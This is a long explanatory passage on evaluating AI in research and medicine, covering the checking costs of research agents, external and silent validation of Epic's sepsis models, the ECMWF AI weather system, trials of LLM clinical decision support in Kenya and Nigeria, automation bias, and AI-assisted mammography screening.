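A research agent is useful only if checking its work takes less time than doing the work without it. Suppose an analysis would take a scientist ten hours, and an agent gets it wrong one time in five. If the scientist can reliably check the result in an hour, and redoes the analysis when it is wrong, they spend three hours on average (one hour of checking plus a fifth of ten hours), which saves seven. If the only way to check is to repeat the whole analysis, the scientist spends at least ten hours and the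 agent saves no time. An agent with a higher error rate can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one if its errors take less time to find.

In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and performs 166 data analyses, using about 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that this work would take an expert about four months, at 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. By that estimate, a scientist who checked everything by repeating it would need just as long.

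In practice, a scientist using Kosmos would check only the statements that matter for the next decision. Kosmos makes this easier by linking each statement to the paper or code it is based on. The links help least with interpretations, which draw on several sources and were wrong most often.

Scientists also have little incentive to check one another's published results. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a *Nature Communications* paper, viewed 22,000 times, that used an AI model to predict the functions of 450 enzymes. Somebody later checked the predictions carefully and found hundreds of errors, but that work received only a fraction of the attention. If agents make such papers easier to produce but not easier to check, more of the errors are likely to go uncorrected.

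Results are easy to check when a task has a known answer, when automatic tests can run on the code, or when a score comes from data the agent cannot access. Formal proofs are also easy to check, because a computer can verify each step, as are predictions that need only a quick laboratory test. The hardest claims to check include that an effect doesn't exist, that a group of patients was the right one to study, and that several results share one explanation. An expert checking these claims has to consider what the agent could have done differently, which may not appear in the finished report.

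AI reviewers might lower the cost of reviewing, but the evidence for them is incomplete. In Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments, the AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the human experts agreed. Because both papers were bad, the experiments don't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

A simpler way to save time is to look first at the records of the agent's work, which can show what needs closer checking. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the code and full logs of any study that an AI system has carried out. In Nadgir and colleagues' reproduction tests, agents that made a targeted repair to the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that rewrote it from scratch. A scientist can see in a few minutes which approach an agent took, and reserve the slower checks for the rewrites.

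## Validation on real records and silent running

A predictive risk model is easier to check than a research agent, because hospital records show which patients later became ill. External validation means testing a finished model on data from a place or time not used to build it. Researchers usually take old records, work out the score the model gave or would have given each patient, and compare the scores with what happened.

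In silent running, the model scores every patient as live data arrive, and the software stores the scores without showing them to staff. This can expose problems that don't show up in tests on old records. For example, a record may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, although the laboratory entered the result an hour later. A test on old records could let the model use that result an hour before it was available, which can't happen with live data.

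### Why a model does worse away from home

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. The patients may be sicker, or a new laboratory analyser may read slightly higher than the old one. Hospitals also differ in whom they test. Some measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, only in patients who look ill. A model trained there can learn to treat any lactate result, even a normal one, as a warning sign, which would be wrong in a hospital that tests everyone on arrival.

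Another cause lies in the labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns to predict. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to diagnose while it develops, so developers have to infer it from the records afterwards. If they date its onset from the doctor's order for antibiotics, the model learns to predict what doctors do. An antibiotic order then strongly predicts a diagnosis that the doctor has already made.

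A model can also score well on its developers' own data because of leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Suppose researchers have five X-rays from each of 200 patients and split the 1,000 images at random into a training set and a test set. Most patients in the test set will also have images in the training set, so the model can score well by recognising patients instead of disease.

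Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the Princeton researchers behind the four-part account of reliability, surveyed reports of such errors in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than older statistical methods, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. Their online list of reproducibility failures later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. Both counts include only papers in which somebody happened to find errors, so they don't show what share of papers has the problem.

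External validation removes the benefit of this kind of leakage, since the model was not trained on data from the new patients. The clue in the labels remains, because doctors in the new hospital also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis. To find that problem, researchers have to check when the model made each prediction.

### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. Its first sepsis model, released in 2018, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

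Epic reported that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 30 and 8, and three without it score 20, 5 and 2. The patient with sepsis scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

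In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

The number of alerts a ward can expect depends on the score the hospital chooses as the trigger, so it can't be worked out from the AUROC alone. Michigan used a score of 6. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, 66 involved sepsis and 181 led to an alert, but only 22 had both. The model therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Only 12% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value), so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

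Even some of the correct alerts added little. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. That is one for every 38 patients with an alert.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated the onset from when the clinician intervened. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he didn't call Epic's analysis wrong.

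Differences between patients also affect performance. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine hospitals' AUROCs, which range from 0.54 to 0.72. After adding two Michigan studies, it reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65, and all 11 results are below Epic's range.

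### Predictions made after the doctor had acted

The 2021 figures still included some predictions from after treatment had begun. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues separated these out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria.

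| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model on the same patients can therefore look very good or no better than guessing, depending on which predictions the researcher counts. Only the last row covers warnings that could have given a doctor new information.

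Part of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from clinicians. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than that of Epic's model. This supports their view that Epic's model relied partly on clinicians' suspicions, as reflected in inputs such as antibiotic orders. The trade publication EHRIntelligence describes another evaluation with a similar result. When researchers set the alert at a higher, more accurate threshold, clinicians had typically acted 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached it.

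### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It used a different statistical method and could be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model first.

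| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old model ran silently on the same patients and did worse than the new one at every site, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model kept most of its discrimination, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

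The other rows show why each hospital has to test the model itself. If Michigan copied Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model gives no dependable score in the first hour unless the laboratory has completed a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then (last row). Counting those patients as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60% to about 42%.

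Alerts remained a burden. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the figure was four to eight alerts per case caught.

The study has a weakness because it tested a model already in use. Its definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. A prediction could then count as correct partly because of the alert, which would favour the new model over the old one running silently. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

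Silent running avoids this problem. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of nearly six months at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, using the revised model trained on the group's own records. The model scored each of 198,494 encounters every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the results. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition used in training, 0.94 under the definition used in US hospital quality reports, and 0.85 under a public-health definition. At the alert threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only about one in nine of those involved sepsis.

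Easy comparisons also raised the 0.89 figure considerably. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and a model can easily rank a sprained ankle below a case of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. The same effect probably helps explain the results in the four-site table, since the typical encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth and about a day at the other two sites.

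Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the revised model did not perform significantly worse on predictions made before treatment. Most of their figures support this, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Another measure of accuracy, which rises when a larger share of alerts are correct, improved under the same restriction. That would be odd if the model had only done worse on the same patients, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients too.

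Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the revised model silently, without tuning it, at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system. They first evaluated it in the usual way, using one score per hospitalisation. This was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

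A doctor can't use that method, because it depends on knowing when sepsis will begin. It also overstates the model's accuracy, since patients without sepsis typically left within five hours and had little time to set off a false alert. The team therefore tested the model at each hour of the stay, to see whether the score at that point predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

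The two 2026 studies with tuned models also examined individual predictions, and found AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 over similar periods. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, but the method may explain more, because comparing patients at the same hour of their stay removes the easy comparisons between new arrivals and people who have been in hospital for days.

An alert that comes before the recorded onset of sepsis can still be late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they would have started seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset under the same definition. Eight written cases are too few to establish a general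 figure, and sepsis is easier to spot on paper than on a busy ward. But if the survey is roughly right, even a model that predicts the recorded onset well would often warn doctors after the best time to act.

Epic responded to the criticism in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the pooled results mostly concern its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate locally. The first point is fair, but the second leaves a good deal of work to hospitals, and many have adopted such tools without validating them locally.

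### A weather model that earned its place

When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced AI, it already had a well-tested alternative, a physics-based system that uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. According to *Weather forecasting takes big step forward with Europe's new AI system* (2025), a *Financial Times* report, ECMWF tested an experimental version for 18 months before the launch.

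ECMWF made its AI system operational on 25 February 2025 and kept the physics-based one running beside it (ECMWF, 2025). The AI system did better on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, with gains of up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025, ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather.

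The centre and its researchers have been open about the weaknesses. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first generation of AI weather models tends to give overly smooth forecasts that lack small-scale features. This can happen because, when a storm's location is uncertain, predicting light rain over the whole area gives a smaller average error than choosing one place. The ensemble version also has a coarser resolution than the physics-based system. Rain forecasts needed work too, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that they improved substantially after the developers added physical constraints. Ocean wave forecasts were added only in the second version, which ECMWF introduced in May 2026.

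The AI system also can't yet replace the physics-based one. It learned from a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with a physics-based model, and it starts each forecast from the physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. An error in that estimate could therefore affect both systems' forecasts, and comparing them might not reveal it.

Good average scores also did not show how the system would handle particular storms. After the launch, ECMWF wrote that it could begin to learn this from forecasters' feedback while both systems ran. This was fairly safe because forecasters could still use the old system when the AI forecast looked wrong.

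Parallel running suits weather forecasting unusually well, because a forecast for Thursday can be checked by Friday and has no effect on the weather. One forecast a day for 18 months gives about 550 comparisons, though fewer independent ones, because neighbouring days have similar weather. A hospital has to wait longer to check a prediction, has to argue about how to define the outcome, and can change the outcome by responding to the prediction.

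### What nobody can see while the model is silent

A silent run can't show whether a model's output would help anyone, because nobody acts on it. Dutta and colleagues make this point about their own results. A warning 3.4 hours before onset helps a patient only if a nurse reads it, a doctor agrees and the antibiotics arrive sooner than they otherwise would. Staff might also stop reading the alerts after a week in which eight out of nine were false.

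Researchers can simulate a software setting in a silent run, but not a person's response to it. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alerts. The average AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced the later alerts that mattered. Researchers can't tell from the stored scores whether a tired doctor would have noticed those later alerts.

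A model may not need good discrimination to benefit patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after alerts based on Epic's model were introduced. Dutta and colleagues treat the result with caution because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the campaign around the alerts may have led staff to record milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

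Switching the alerts on shows how they affect people but distorts measurements of their accuracy. If a correct alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it damages any organs, the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, and the hospital counts the alert as false.

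## Trials with clinicians and patients

In a trial, researchers randomly assign clinicians or patients to use an AI system or go without it, then compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Unlike a silent run, a trial tests the system and its user together, so the result also depends on how often doctors ignore correct warnings and catch wrong ones.

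Researchers who test clinical software often randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician can't easily set aside what they learned from the software when they treat the next patient without it. This design is called a cluster-randomised trial, and each clinician's patients form a cluster. It needs more patients than a trial that randomises them individually, because twenty patients of one clinician provide less information than twenty patients of twenty different clinicians.

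### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, see most patients, often with no senior colleague to ask. As a clinical officer types notes, Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o with a summary of local guidelines. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still decides what to do.

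In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. To measure error rates, 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The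 published figures imply that they made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without the tool, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

Achieving these results took a good deal of work beyond installing the software. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Penda's staff watched clinicians and found that the tool had become slow because so many people were using it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so advice on the prescription came too late. Engineers made the tool faster, and managers asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. They also coached clinicians and told them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate then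 fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others.

Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool during that first month, a difference that could be due to chance. Korom and colleagues take the later improvement as evidence that the coaching mattered. That is plausible, but the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, and the software had also improved in the meantime. A clinic that installs the tool without the coaching may not get the same benefit.

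The study also has some weaknesses as a measure of care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappas of 0.22 to 0.29). They also saw only the notes, so they couldn't distinguish a clinician who asked the right question but didn't record it from one who never asked. This matters because clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% under the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because AI Consult also uses an LLM to assess the notes, so clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model rates well. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

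Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

### Better notes without a measurable change in outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied patients' outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants who did not know each patient's group phoned patients on days 3 and 14. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffering a safety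 problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each case, also without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the first clinic, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that is the adjusted figure, and its interval includes no effect.

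The notes clearly improved. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. There are several ways better notes and plans could leave the outcome almost unchanged.

One is a lack of statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving the failure rate would be a large effect for a tool that only gives advice. By the same method, they would have needed more than 30,000 patients to detect a fall to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a very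 large benefit is unlikely but a useful one is still possible. Since the model costs about four cents per patient, preventing even two or three failures per 1,000 might be worthwhile.

Most of these patients would also have recovered anyway. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient still recovers. Korom and colleagues found that patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%, compared with 12% of those who received only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for. Other benefits take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure, for example, mainly prevents strokes and heart attacks years later.

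The notes may also have improved more than the care. AI Consult let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, but patients do not always receive or follow a recorded plan. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in correct antibiotic use, in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, or in the diagnosis and referral of malnourished children, but those comparisons were imprecise. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient.

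The trial may have understated the tool's effect. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from one another, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. The tool might have helped more in clinics with less supervision. To find out whether the care itself improved, researchers need an assessment that does not rely on the clinician's notes.

### The same patients, judged from notes and in person

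*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compares care plans written before and after LLM feedback at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, an LLM commented on it, and the health worker wrote a revised version. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, so neither plan affected the patient's care. Later, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including those whose physician had not ordered the tests.

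The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients after seeing the LLM's advice, and for 95% of patients they reported that it had helped them provide better care. Academic physicians who reviewed the notes of 59 patients preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little difference.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the LLM's advice |
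|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 59 | 63% | 16 points lower |
| Treating physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | 4 points lower (could be chance) |
| Treating physicians, main sample | 450 | 64% | 1 point lower (could be chance) |

The treating physicians did see small improvements. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. But the revised plans included slightly more tests that the physicians considered useless.

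The laboratory results were mixed too. After the LLM's advice, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They also dropped one that would have been positive, because a health worker misapplied the advice. They added 27 anaemia tests, and only one was positive, although about 11% of patients in the wider screening had anaemia. So low a rate could be chance with so few tests, but it gives no sign that the LLM picked out patients who were more likely to have anaemia.

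These findings weaken but don't settle the case that better notes in Kenya meant better care, since the evidence for better diagnoses and plans there also came from notes. The researchers chose the 59 patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. Much of the disagreement between the two groups of physicians was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM had recommended more treatment. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to future strokes, while the treating physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work.

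The treating physicians were also an imperfect standard, because they failed to order a test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. A plan can therefore move further from the physician's and still be better for the patient. The laboratory tests don't have this problem, but they cover only three conditions, and the study took place in the dry season, when malaria is rare.

### How well people filter the advice

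Developers often rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, which requires the person to accept good advice and reject bad advice. In Nigeria, the LLM made nearly four recommendations per patient. Health workers followed 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away, according to figures derived from Abaluck and colleagues' counts. The researchers had told them that the advice might be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with. Another LLM sorted the recommendations into the two groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but health workers evidently did little to separate good advice from bad.

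For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from Kenya. The records dated from 2024, when clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the tool, AI Consult. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (8%), most often an unsuitable medicine. In 67 of those records, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. In 62% of all the records, clinicians had changed nothing in response to the tool, so they seem to have taken up harmful advice more readily than advice in general. The reviewers saw only the records, so they couldn't be sure why a clinician had made a particular decision. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed by the advice.

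In the later trial, the bigger problem was that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response justified only 28% of the time. The tool might have had a larger effect on patients if clinicians had acted on more of the good advice.

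None of these studies can show whether the person didn't know the right answer or fell into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Qazi and colleagues tested for automation bias in a 2025 experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Every physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

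Physicians who received some wrong advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice was always correct. Wrong advice therefore harmed the reasoning even of doctors who had learned that these systems make mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how the physicians would have done without any advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of useful help. Mistakes on written cases also have no consequences, and doctors might check more carefully with a real patient. On the other hand, errors in half of the cases should be easier to notice than the occasional error of a good system.

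Developers can make an AI system's statements easier to check. Scout, a tool built at Duke University's health system in North Carolina, searches a patient's electronic health record and links each of its statements to the source passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues asked 20 doctors, nurses and other staff to complete ten tasks each, such as preparing a cancer patient's history for a meeting of specialists. Each person did five tasks with Scout and five with the record system alone, in random order. This crossover design removes much of the effect of differences between people, because each person's results with Scout are compared with their own results without it.

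The average time per task fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the time spent waiting for Scout. Senior physicians then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing how the participants had produced them. The trial tested for non-inferiority, which means that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, here half a point. Scout met this standard for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Results produced with Scout scored 0.8 points higher for completeness. They also scored an average of 0.2 points higher for accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance.

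Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident in information they found themselves. If so, some of the lost confidence may be useful, because it gives users a reason to check. The trial was small, the physician who wrote each set of tasks also scored it, and nobody measured patient outcomes.

Automated checks can be wrong and need to be reviewed. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare Scout's statements with the records, then reviewed its results for five patients by hand. GPT-4.1 had marked 17 of 187 statements as unsupported, but the records supported 11 of those 17.

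### Members of the public

People without medical training have a harder job, because they must decide what to tell the system as well as what to believe. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to say what condition the person in the scenario might have and what that person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to get help from one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any other source they liked, such as a search engine.

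| | Models given the scenario directly | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | fewer than 44.2% |

People who used the models did no better than those who used other sources. The models evidently had the medical knowledge to name the conditions, but much of it didn't reach users, who left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. The gap between how the models did alone and how people did with them was much smaller for choosing a course of action, partly because the models alone were not very good at it.

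Bean and colleagues also tried having another LLM play the patient, which is cheaper than using human participants, but the results did not predict how real people would do. This matters for the many tests in which doctors rate a chatbot's answers to complete, well-written questions, such as Xiao and colleagues' study of questions about breathing problems, described earlier. That study measured the quality of the advice, but a patient who forgets to mention a symptom may never get that advice.

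The participants were not ill and had to work from a description. A sick person knows more about the symptoms but may be frightened or confused, so it is hard to say whether real patients would do better or worse. All three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions when a description is incomplete. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with people to show that this solves the problem.

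### A narrow system in breast screening

The strongest trial evidence for medical AI comes from a much narrower task, reading screening mammograms. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues tested an alternative in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which included about 106,000 women in Sweden. Software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists.

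The new method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the number of readings by 44%. False alarms barely increased. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings because screening missed them or they grew quickly. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This showed that the new method was not worse by more than the agreed margin, but it did not show that the method was better.

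Several features of the task probably helped. The software always receives the same kind of image and returns the same kind of score, and its developers didn't change it during the trial. It could also fit into radiologists' existing routine. Doctors can confirm breast cancer in a laboratory, whereas physicians often disagreed about whether a visit in Kenya contained an error. MASAI tested one company's product with Swedish radiologists, so another country or product would need its own evidence. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, which take much longer to count.

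### Slow trials, new models and rare harms

MASAI began in 2021 and produced its final results almost five years later. That delay was acceptable because the software stayed the same, but general-purpose models change much faster. The trial of AI Consult ended in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. Within days of its publication, Xiao and colleagues were testing ChatGPT-5.5. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

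Penda designed AI Consult so that Penda can replace the model without rebuilding the rest of the tool. A better model would probably give better advice, but it might also raise more alerts, or write longer ones that clinicians stop reading. The trial can't show whether the benefits or harms would stay the same with a new model. Its findings about people may stay relevant for longer. For example, if clinicians are too busy to act on good advice, a more accurate model will not give them more time.

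Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were admitted to hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but there were so few that the odds of death or admission with the tool could have been anywhere from 70% lower to nearly twice as high. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a wrong recommendation might do the most damage. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, a trial of this size would have about a 40% chance of including no such case. Even if it included one, reviewers would have to distinguish it from the deaths and hospital admissions that occur in ordinary care.

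## Observation of systems in everyday use

Once a hospital starts using an AI system routinely, researchers can observe it on far more cases than a trial can include, and on patients a trial would have excluded. They can also see problems outside the model, such as a slow network. But they usually lack a comparable group of clinicians working without the system.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

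*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known early study of this kind. It examined a Google system that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The system had been about as accurate as specialists on stored photographs. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses who used it at clinics in Thailand.

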